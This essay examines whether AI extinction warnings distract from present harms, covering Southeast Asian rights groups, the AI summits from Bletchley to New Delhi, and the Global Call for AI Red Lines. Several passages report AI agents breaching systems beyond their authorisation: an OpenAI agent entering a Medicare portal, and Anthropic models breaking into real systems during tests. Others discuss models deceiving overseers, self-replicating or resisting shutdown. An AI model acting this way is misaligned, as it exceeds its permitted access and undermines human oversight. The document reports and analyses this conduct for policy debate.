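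None of these critics was speaking for a Southeast Asian group. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* comes somewhat closer, since it considers the Global South as a whole. It argues that nobody should play down existential risk entirely, but it questions calling it the most important risk and asks whose livelihoods that fear protects. It also argues that the usual alternative, a focus on immediate harm, fails to capture what AI may do to poorer countries.

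### Who loses the money and the time

The limited resources of rights groups in the region don't show that one cause takes money from another. The $336 million is cited without a comparable figure for accountability work, and a donor who worries about extinction might never have paid for a privacy lawyer in Jakarta. Rights groups have lost nothing if that money is additional, but they have lost a good deal if a foundation with a fixed AI budget moves part of it from work on surveillance to work on alignment. Müller and Spielkamp don't distinguish between these two cases.

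Critics who make this charge are more persuasive about funders' influence on policy. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a specialist with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder with a particular view of AI could put staff close to legislators, but not what the senators would otherwise have discussed. The example also comes from Washington rather than Southeast Asia.

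The agendas of Southeast Asian rights groups show little sign that extinction warnings have displaced other concerns. The warnings have hardly entered local records of harm, so they can't have pushed much out of them. Displacement is more likely in the Philippine legislature, where debating the House bills' European-style rules for very large models leaves lawmakers less time for automated dismissals. But the same bills also cover employment and education, so one debate could address both. Showing that extinction warnings had displaced other work in the region would require comparing several years of grants and committee agendas.

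### What the survey experiments measured

Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. The first group's were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second's about immediate harms, and the third's about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were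 within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

Readers who saw headlines about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. On the whole, their ratings of immediate harm did not fall, contrary to the charge that such headlines distract from it.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
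|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these numbers are too uncertain to mean much. Once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested, only the +0.18 was clearly different from zero, and it points away from distraction. The −0.42 points towards distraction and came very close to the usual threshold for significance, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi state in their title and discussion that such narratives do not distract, which is a little too confident. They are more careful in their results section, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

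This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget present abuses, but much weaker evidence about money and policy. Participants could give both kinds of risk in the table a high rating, whereas a foundation or ministry has a budget, and spending more on one thing often means spending less on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also interprets the experiments as evidence about individuals that does not settle questions about funding, agenda-setting or regulators' attention.

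American and British participants read headlines in the style of an American newspaper a few minutes before they answered. People in Indonesia or the Philippines may also respond differently, for instance because fewer of them have encountered the extinction debate, or because they have more experience of the police using new technology against critics. Even an exact replication in Manila would measure Filipinos' concern about AI, not whether FMA's next grant application had become harder to win.

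### How speculative is the danger?

Müller and Spielkamp's best argument here is about probabilities. People who rank extinction first often multiply a small chance of it by an enormous loss, which may include all future generations. The result is so large that no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh it. But the estimate of that small chance is an opinion. Hoes and Gilardi mention a well-known survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the probability of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Nobody can check that number against past cases, as one could with coin tosses or car insurance claims.

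This is a strong objection to exact rankings but a weaker one to worrying about the risk at all, because governments also have to prepare for pandemics and wars that have no close precedent. Müller and Spielkamp rely on a similar judgment. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that weaker democracies would cooperate less, and that the world might then fail to deal with existential threats. They call this path about as plausible as one that starts with misaligned AI. They may be right, but there is no record of past cases to support this path either.

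Part of the frontier agenda also became less speculative in 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of the breach until September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

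Critics can still call extinction hypothetical, even though AI agents have now entered systems their developers never meant them to enter. These incidents fall well short of loss of control. The Australian prime minister described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

Such incidents are also hard to classify as only a present harm or only a future one. A breach of a health data portal resembles the cases FMA has worked on for years. It is a possible violation of privacy, an identifiable company is responsible, and months passed before the authorities knew. To a frontier safety researcher, the same event is an early sign that agents don't reliably stay within the limits people set. Both can ask for prompt disclosure, because neither can study an incident that a company keeps to itself.

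### A foreign problem?

Southeast Asia builds few of the most capable models, which raises another doubt. Extinction warnings come from the places where the large laboratories are, so perhaps those places should deal with them. This is similar to the objection in the *Inquirer* to copying European thresholds, that the Philippines would be regulating an industry it doesn't have.

In a memorandum on 6 July 2026, the Philippine central bank warned the banks and other financial institutions it supervises that frontier AI systems could find weaknesses in software, work out how to exploit them, and carry out multi-stage attacks with very little human help, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP tells financial firms to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Access to these systems was still restricted, but the bank expected that criminals might eventually use similar abilities against financial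 institutions, their suppliers and critical infrastructure. The bank was warning about a harm that had not yet happened, based on what the best models abroad could do.

SunStar's *Banks urged to bolster cyber defenses vs AI-driven threats* lists ordinary remedies: an up-to-date inventory of digital systems, multi-factor authentication, limits on unnecessary internet exposure, AI tools for detecting attacks, and plans to keep services running during an attack. Most of these would also protect customers from criminals who don't use AI. Preparing for a future danger therefore doesn't always come at the expense of present needs, though the central bank's measures serve both unusually well.

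The Philippines was not alone. In April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that these models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an attack from months to hours. *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reported that banking associations from across ASEAN met in Makati in November and agreed to develop a common baseline for AI governance and cooperate against AI-driven attacks and fraud.

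These documents show that a model built in California can be a practical problem for a bank in Manila. However, they concern criminals who misuse AI and say little about whether AI might escape human control. They also come from a central bank, a cybersecurity agency and banking associations, which have their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks. A rights group could accept the whole memorandum and still regard extinction as a matter for the countries that train the models. But if a system did escape control, people in Southeast Asia would be exposed to it like everyone else, with little say over the companies that had built it.

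### The safety advocates' reply

Advocates of the frontier agenda usually answer that nobody has to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. The introduction to the 2023 statement referred to a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", and the statement doesn't rank extinction above present harm from AI. In an October 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in asking for American policies against both present harms and emerging threats.

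The list of signatories to the superintelligence statement supports this reply. It includes Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who said that AI could advance human rights but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity". She evidently thinks the warning and the rights agenda belong together. Sangma, whom organisers would be much less likely to ask to sign such a statement, had reached a similar position.

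Advocates can add that some measures serve both sides. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents would help someone whose medical records an agent had exposed, as well as researchers looking for early signs of loss of control. Advocates can also point out that a real risk doesn't become smaller because the people who warn about it most loudly are well funded.

That reply shows that extinction warnings don't have to distract, but not that they never do. A text can mention civil liberties without asking for anything that would protect them. The superintelligence statement demands only a conditional ban on one kind of AI. Even if every government adopted it, police in Manipur could still use facial recognition and Philippine officials could still red-tag activists. Müller and Spielkamp also have a point that a funder who multiplies small probabilities by trillions of future lives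 will always put extinction first, whatever it says publicly about balance. Not all safety advocates reason this way, so the objection applies only to some of them.

In Southeast Asia, the remaining charge is mostly about who sets the agenda. Sangma writes that the few Indigenous people from the Global South who get into meetings on technology policy often leave feeling patronized by industry leaders. She does not dispute the warning about extinction, but she doubts that states and corporations, left to themselves, would regulate AI in the interests of marginalized people. More money for alignment research would not remove that doubt.

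## The AI summits and the charge that they legitimise developers

Sangma's complaint was about what happens in technology policy meetings. The best-known meetings on AI are a series of international summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The next is due in Geneva in 2027. Critics say the summits legitimise AI developers by making them look responsible and giving them a say in their own regulation. Most of these critics work outside Southeast Asia, probably because the region's rights groups had little contact with the early summits.

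### Bletchley

The British government wanted the Bletchley summit to produce the first international statement on the risks of frontier AI. Governments agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or problems of control. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore were among the 28 countries represented, so their governments had accepted a warning about loss of control. EngageMedia's later scale of AI incidents has no category for that risk.

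Southeast Asian rights groups were not at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK. The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries under academia and civil society, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The only one from Southeast Asia is the National University of Singapore. Another 40 places went to industry and related bodies, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

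Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Three British bodies, Connected by Data, Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), coordinated the letter. The full text, which the TUC published, objects to a "closed door event" preoccupied with the remote risks of frontier systems, whose makers were also trying to influence how governments would regulate them. It lists existing harms such as dismissal by algorithm, biometric surveillance and unfair profiling for loans. The letter makes both the distraction charge and the legitimation charge, but it also argues that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

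No Southeast Asian group appears among the signatories that the organisers named. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Article 19, Access Now, Privacy International and several trade union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* adds more names, mostly British. The organisers put the complete list on a separate website, so a smaller group from the region may have signed. One signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, has member unions in 167 countries and territories, so it almost certainly represented some Southeast Asian workers, but only as part of its worldwide membership.

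A different letter, published in 2023 months before the Bletchley summit, had at least one Southeast Asian signatory. Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar Internet Project joined digital justice advocates from several continents in objecting to white men's dominance of the AI debate, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. The letter pointed to the many press profiles of Geoffrey Hinton, who had begun warning about AI's dangers. It came out a week after the White House hosted the chief executives of Google and Microsoft to discuss responsible AI.

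Some of the civil society guests at Bletchley were critical too. Twelve organisations and experts from Britain and the United States signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) during the summit. They asked for enforceable rules instead of voluntary measures, and wrote that companies must not "mark their own homework". They also acknowledged that they were "a limited few" and asked governments to include people from outside the Global North.

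### Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Sources differ on which Southeast Asian governments took part. Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)*, an article about the region's exclusion from AI policy, reports that Singapore sent the region's only delegation. The UK government's official participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), also includes the Philippines. *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) identifies the Philippine representative as Ivan John Uy, then the country's secretary for information and communications technology.

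The mistake probably arose because there were two agreements. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in the leaders' declaration of 21 May, but ministers from Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore joined a longer statement the next day. Indonesia is missing from the participants list, so either the list is incomplete or Indonesia joined the statement without sending a delegation that the organisers counted.

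The ministers' statement covers loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley text. The ministers recognised that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Nine academic and civil society bodies were on the Seoul list, half as many as the companies and industry bodies, and none came from Southeast Asia.

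In Seoul, companies made their own promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining what level of risk from a model it would itself consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

For the Paris summit, France replaced "safety" with "action" in the name and put public-interest AI, jobs and energy on the agenda. The final statement, published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists four Southeast Asian signatories: Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The Philippines had joined both earlier texts but is not listed. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement notes the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul in half a sentence and omits the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

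The Paris statement calls the summit's approach "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive". Amnesty International Ireland published the view that the role given to civil society and human rights activists in the main programme was "wholly inadequate". Amnesty complained that the organisers had not helped advocates who needed visas for France. The lack of help would have been an obstacle for many Southeast Asian activists, although Amnesty did not name any who were kept away by it.

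### New Delhi

The Indian summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in a Global Majority country and the first that did not require an invitation. India called it the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, or "chakras", including social empowerment and wider access to AI resources. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley.

EngageMedia took an early interest in the summit. In *DRAPAC Series*, Soriano (2025) announced an online learning call for 10 December to examine the summit's seven themes, identify issues they left out and find ways for civil society to take part. The announcement calls the summit a "critical forum" for raising the risks and opportunities of AI, so at least one Southeast Asian rights group thought it worth trying to influence. But none of the four guest speakers represented a Southeast Asian organisation.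 Three had worked for Indian research or advocacy groups, and the fourth was an AI ethics manager at Globethics.

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups, worked with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi to help 52 civil society leaders get to Delhi. Most came from the Global Majority. The Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists Southeast Asia among their regions but gives no number for it.

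Few people from Southeast Asia took part in the partners' own events. Their convening on 17 February, an official satellite event, drew more than 400 people. The summary lists about 15 from Southeast and East Asia combined, or 5% of those it sorts by region, compared with 71 from North America. The 15 include officials and company staff, so very few Southeast Asian rights advocates may have attended. The partners had earlier held seven preparatory events in Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi, Geneva and Barcelona (twice), but none in Southeast Asia.

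*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports a complaint by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The summit fell on Lunar New Year's Day itself. Both occasions matter a great deal in Southeast Asia, so the dates are unlikely to have helped the summit's reception there.

The organisers kept civil society attendees out on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. They write from the two organisations that ran the convening, so they had good access and some reason to stress what it achieved. Even so, they describe a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups are increasingly invited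 to speak but have almost no influence over agendas and decisions. Alanoca and Okolo call this corporate capture, and report that the summit's only all-women panel, where Nelson made her complaint, was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* goes further, calling strong civil society engagement on rights "woefully absent from the start". This is hard to accept as a description of attendance, since the convening alone drew over 100 civil society groups, but it fits the outcome better if it means that they had little influence. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times but does not contain "safety" or "human rights".

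| Summit | Southeast Asian governments behind the final text | Non-governmental bodies from the region |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | National University of Singapore |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders: Singapore. Ministers: Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | None on the official list |
| Paris, 2025 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand | No list with the statement |
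| New Delhi, 2026 | Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore | A few people at satellite events |

In Southeast Asia, only Indonesia and Singapore supported a text at all four summits. Malaysia and Vietnam supported none, although they may have attended, since about 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, and only 90 endorsed the declaration. A group such as CIJ in Kuala Lumpur therefore cannot cite a summit promise by its own government. Myanmar's endorsement shows how little the latest text requires. The country's army, which seized power in 2021, had nothing to object to in a declaration that leaves out human rights.

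### Who sets the agenda

The charge that the AI summits legitimise developers combines three claims: developers help set the agenda, their voluntary pledges take the place of binding rules, and civil society groups lend the events credibility without gaining influence. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made all three claims in an essay a month before the New Delhi summit. The institute warned that voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before.

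Two Malaysian think-tank researchers had raised similar concerns in *Digital Governance* before the first summit (Gong and Tan, 2023). They doubted that industry self-regulation would work, noting that Microsoft and Twitter had just dismantled their ethics teams. They wanted a binding global framework and an independent fund, paid for by powerful states and big technology companies, to help underrepresented people take part in AI governance. They also warned against tokenism, which they contrasted with a real share of "agenda-setting and decision-making power". Tan also wrote EngageMedia's early reports, so the article is not an independent regional perspective.

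Companies had access to the summits. AI Now reports that the organisers have consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants. The guest lists for Bletchley and Seoul show which companies attended, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. Governments also had their own reasons to please developers. France secured investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week in Delhi as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". A host that wants data centres may choose an agenda that suits developers without any lobbying. Rights groups would dislike the result just as much, but they would have to direct more of their pressure at their own governments.

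### Pledges in place of laws

Sunak gave some support to critics' claim about binding rules. In a speech a week before Bletchley, he said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The later summits did not move towards binding rules either. The Paris statement only noted the Seoul commitments, and the New Delhi Declaration does not mention them. Hickok and colleagues found no mechanism for tracking whether anyone has kept the promises made at one summit by the next.

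The newest American pledges are more specific. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

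This partly meets the Bletchley guests' demand that companies stop assessing themselves. But the companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. The accord also gives no new remedy to people in Manila or Jakarta harmed by these companies' models. FMA's proposal for a local representative with legal obligations would address that directly, if Congress passed it and could enforce it.

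It is harder to show that pledges have prevented laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, between the Bletchley and Paris summits, so voluntary commitments did not stop a legislature that wanted to act. In Southeast Asia, the Philippine government joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts, yet most of the AI bills in its House of Representatives borrow from the European law. Pledges may still weaken the case for legislation by letting ministers answer that companies are already dealing with the problem. Showing this in Southeast Asia would require an example of a minister or legislator who dropped a rule and cited the pledges as the reason, and the regional groups' published complaints don't include one.

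### Attendance without influence

The official lists for the Bletchley and Seoul summits include no Southeast Asian rights groups, so these groups can't have lent the summits much credibility. Their grievance about those summits is exclusion. Critics sometimes conflate this with the complaint about being included for appearances, but an excluded group wants an invitation, while one that feels used may do better to refuse.

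The charge fits the later summits better. The Paris statement lists civil society representatives among the participants and calls the summit inclusive. The New Delhi Declaration praises a "multistakeholder approach", though the organisers had shut civil society out on the most important day. In both cases governments used civil society's presence to portray the event favourably, regardless of what the attendees thought of it.

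Civil society groups did have some influence in Delhi. The Global Network Initiative and its partner spent almost a year urging Indian officials to include civil society, and joined two expert groups that helped shape commitments on multilingual AI. Better performance in local languages would matter in Southeast Asia, where Tan had warned in 2019 that systems trained on American or British data would fit badly. But these commitments were voluntary and led by industry, so civil society's clearest success was to improve the kind of pledge that critics object to. Google and Amazon also helped sponsor the February convening. Hickok and colleagues still criticised Big Tech's prominence at the summit soon afterwards, which suggests that the sponsorship did not deter them.

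AI Now asks whether groups that want to hold technology companies to account should attend the summits, since they might achieve more through national and local campaigns. For a small organisation in Southeast Asia, this is largely a question of money and staff. FMA's workshops led to proposals for bills already before Congress, which look like a better use of both than a trip to a summit that produces a non-binding text. EngageMedia's online call was a cheap compromise that let people study the agenda without paying for flights.

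### What the summits produced

Defenders of the summits can point out that Britain used Bletchley to launch the first government AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. A British minister told Parliament that the meeting had built a shared understanding of the risks among governments, companies, academics and civil society. According to a UK government press release, governments agreed in Seoul to connect such bodies, including those of the United States, Japan and Singapore, in a network to share information about models and track harms and safety incidents.

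Bletchley also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, and ministers at the Seoul summit welcomed its interim version. The report gives countries without large AI laboratories an account of the evidence that does not come from developers' publicity. An official in Jakarta can use it without first building a testing programme.

These results weaken the claim that summits only produce good publicity. Sunak had complained that only the organisations developing the technology were testing its safety, and a public institute with its own experts begins to change that. But an institute without legal powers depends on companies to let it test their models, and it can't order them not to release one. Its tests may also miss much of what concerns EngageMedia and FMA, such as job losses.

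The charge is also weaker against safety advocates than against the summits' voluntary format. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, joined AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League in signing a demand by guests at the Bletchley summit for enforceable rules. The Future of Life Institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which no company pledge could achieve. People who fear extinction have a strong reason to distrust voluntary commitments, because a developer racing its competitors can abandon a promise just when it matters. Rights groups that want binding law therefore have allies among the people whose warnings inspired the first summit, even if the two groups would write different laws.

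### From "safety" to "impact"

The New Delhi summit addressed several complaints that people in the Global Majority had made about Bletchley. It took place in a Global Majority country and admitted the public. Its declaration is about skills, affordable access to AI, and innovation suited to local needs, and it omits the remote existential risks that had annoyed the signatories of the 2023 letter.

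Rights groups were still dissatisfied, because binding protections against present abuses had not replaced those risks on the agenda. Wider access to AI does not in itself protect people from police who use it. Amnesty International wrote that the language of sovereignty and "democratisation" fed a race for power and economic growth, while speakers did not address facial recognition and automated welfare decisions in India itself. AI Now had asked beforehand whether support for more languages would help local alternatives or bring American products to more customers.

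This also counts against the distraction charge. If attention to extinction had been the main reason surveillance and dismissals were kept off the agenda, a summit that ignored extinction should have done better on them. Instead, it focused on investment and access. One summit can't settle the matter, since India had its own aims and the American government had by then turned against regulation. But rights groups and frontier safety advocates both lost ground between Bletchley and New Delhi, which suggests that neither was the other's main obstacle.

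Geneva may be harder for Southeast Asian groups to reach. Alanoca and Okolo point to visas and the cost of one of the world's most expensive cities, and ask for real support for those who need it. Hickok and colleagues note that the summits have no permanent secretariat and no agreed way of choosing hosts, so groups cannot plan or raise money far ahead. They want the organisers to let civil society help write the agenda and to track what happens to each commitment.

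Other groups are making the same case to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs its own annual AI summit in Geneva. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (July 2026), civil society organisations and individuals welcomed the agency's new commission on AI and stressed the need for meaningful participation. The Global Network Initiative also planned a session with the Swiss government at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, to discuss what should be done differently in Geneva.

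## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 some safety advocates and rights groups began asking governments to go beyond voluntary pledges and prohibit certain AI uses or behaviours, called red lines, whatever their benefits. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and the Manushya Foundation, the feminist rights group based in Thailand, both signed the campaign's text. This is the clearest case of agreement between frontier safety advocates and a Southeast Asian rights group.

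### The text and its organisers

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is four short paragraphs long. The signatories warn that AI could increase the risk of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". They add that many experts expect AI to become harder for humans to control. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but they don't say what the red lines should be.

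Three nonprofit or academic bodies working on AI safety and governance organised the launch: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by 22 September 2025, according to the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website later gave the totals as over 300 people and 90 organisations.

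Some of the signatories had been on opposite sides before. Kate Crawford, whose 2016 article became a source for the distraction charge, signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the letter calling the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity, also signed, as did Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals.

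### Who signed in Southeast Asia

Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced the campaign at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. In the press release she warned of "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violations". Her warning of epistemic chaos, a breakdown in people's shared sense of what is true, continues her long criticism of social media, and engineered pandemics are a standard concern of the frontier agenda. She signed as an individual, and Rappler, the Philippine news site she co-founded and runs, is not on the list of organisations.

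Two organisations on that list, Manushya and AI Safety Vietnam, are recognisably Southeast Asian nonprofits. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* page also lists several people from the region, including Donny Utoyo, founder of the Indonesian group ICT Watch; Abdul Rahman Ma'mun, a former chairman of Indonesia's Central Information Commission; Alexander Gonzalez Flor, an emeritus professor at the University of the Philippines; and two leaders of AI Safety Asia.

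FORUM-ASIA, the largest regional network in this debate, was not on the list of organisations at the end of July 2026, and neither were EngageMedia, FMA and CIJ. Organisations join by filling in a form on the website, so a group's absence doesn't show that it refused.

### Uses and behaviours

The website gives ten examples of possible red lines, though the campaign does not endorse any specific one and wants scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. It divides the examples into uses (what people do with AI) and behaviours (what the systems can do). A group worried mainly about state abuse could support red lines on most of the uses for reasons it already has.

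| Suggested prohibition | Kind | Support on existing rights grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | Yes: privacy and free expression |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Yes: right to life, accountability for killings |
| AI authority over nuclear launches | Use | Yes: right to life |
| AI that poses as a human | Use | Yes: protection from deception |
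| AI-generated child abuse images and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | Yes: children's rights |
| Mass manipulation by AI that persuades better than human experts | Use | Partly: free elections, but the threshold concerns capability |
| Uncontrolled release of AI that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Partly: privacy and essential services |
| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Partly: right to life, but the danger depends on what models can do |
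| AI that copies or greatly improves itself without authorisation | Behaviour | Hardly any |
| AI that people can't shut down once they lose control of it | Behaviour | Little, apart from a general demand for human oversight |

Regional groups had already asked for versions of several of these red lines. The activists who met in Bangkok in 2019 demanded a ban on autonomous weapons, and the civil society recommendations from Kuala Lumpur in 2025 included disclosing when AI is in use. Participants in FMA's workshops put AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the top tier of their risk map. A group can hold any of these positions without believing that AI will escape human control.

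The prohibition on mass surveillance also has a diplomatic precedent. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Southeast Asian governments have therefore accepted the principle, but the recommendation isn't legally binding. Surveillance of activists was still among the top risks on FMA's map in 2026.

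The suggested red line on persuasion, given as an example, only partly fits regional concerns. Jun-E Tan warned in 2020 about personalised political advertising and AI-written disinformation. The red line would apply only to systems more persuasive than human experts, so a political party could flood an election with cheap, mediocre propaganda without crossing it.

The case for a red line on self-replication depends almost entirely on the frontier argument. A program that copies itself to another computer doesn't necessarily violate anyone's rights, but people might be unable to find and stop every copy, and the copies might act against human interests. The campaign's website cites forecasts published by Google DeepMind in 2024, in which experts' median date for AI that can replicate and spread on the internet by itself was 2027. Someone who thinks such forecasts are baseless has little reason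 to put political effort into this red line.

The shutdown rule draws on the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which dozens of civil society organisations supported. Under those guidelines, an institution must shut down any system over which it can no longer keep meaningful human control.

Rights advocates use the term "red lines" differently. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the UN General Assembly to establish red lines for AI systems that undermine human rights and to terminate those already in use. UN experts quoted on ReliefWeb likewise called for red lines on systems incompatible with human rights, such as real-time facial recognition. These proposals would switch a system off because of what its owner does with it. A police camera network that obeys every command would pass the campaign's shutdown test but could still be unacceptable to CAIDP.

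### Leaving out "extinction"

The call refers to "unprecedented dangers" and the loss of "meaningful human control" but does not mention extinction. When a reader sympathetic to AI safety expressed disappointment at this in an online discussion, the organisers replied that they had hesitated before deliberately leaving the word out. They said that including it would have prevented most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and that they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible.

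The organisers also had a substantive reason for leaving out the word "extinction". Loss of meaningful human control would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so a rule that prevented that loss could also prevent those outcomes. Early feedback from signatories suggested that policymakers and the public found loss of control a more concrete idea than extinction. The organisers concluded that using the word in this text would do more harm than good.

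They are right that people can agree to prevent loss of control without agreeing on what would follow. Their claim about who would have refused to sign is harder to assess, because they have published no comparison of drafts. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed both this call and, a month later, the superintelligence statement, whose organisers did mention extinction. A mention of extinction would therefore probably not have stopped her from signing this call.

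The word "existential" may have become more acceptable in human rights circles. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. He asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also raised AI's effects on employment in the same speech. The Third World Network, a civil society organisation in Penang, reported the warning in Raja's *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat* (2026). This shows that the network is interested in the subject, but not that it agrees with him.

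### Manushya's view of states and companies

Manushya set out its position on digital governance in *Defending the Defenders* (2026), which it submitted to Türk's office in March. The submission holds states and technology companies jointly responsible for repression and declines to give a "two-sided account". It argues that governments use vague laws to punish criticism, while companies collect the data and run the platforms that make critics easier to find.

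The submission consists mostly of cases. In Thailand, the politician and rights defender Chonthicha Jangrew was sentenced to two years and eight months for a Facebook post. In the Philippines, a government task force used Facebook to spread its accusations against activists. In Manushya's most serious example, the telecommunications company Telenor gave user data to Myanmar's military after the 2021 coup. Manushya writes that the army used call records to track Zay Yar Thaw, whom it later executed.

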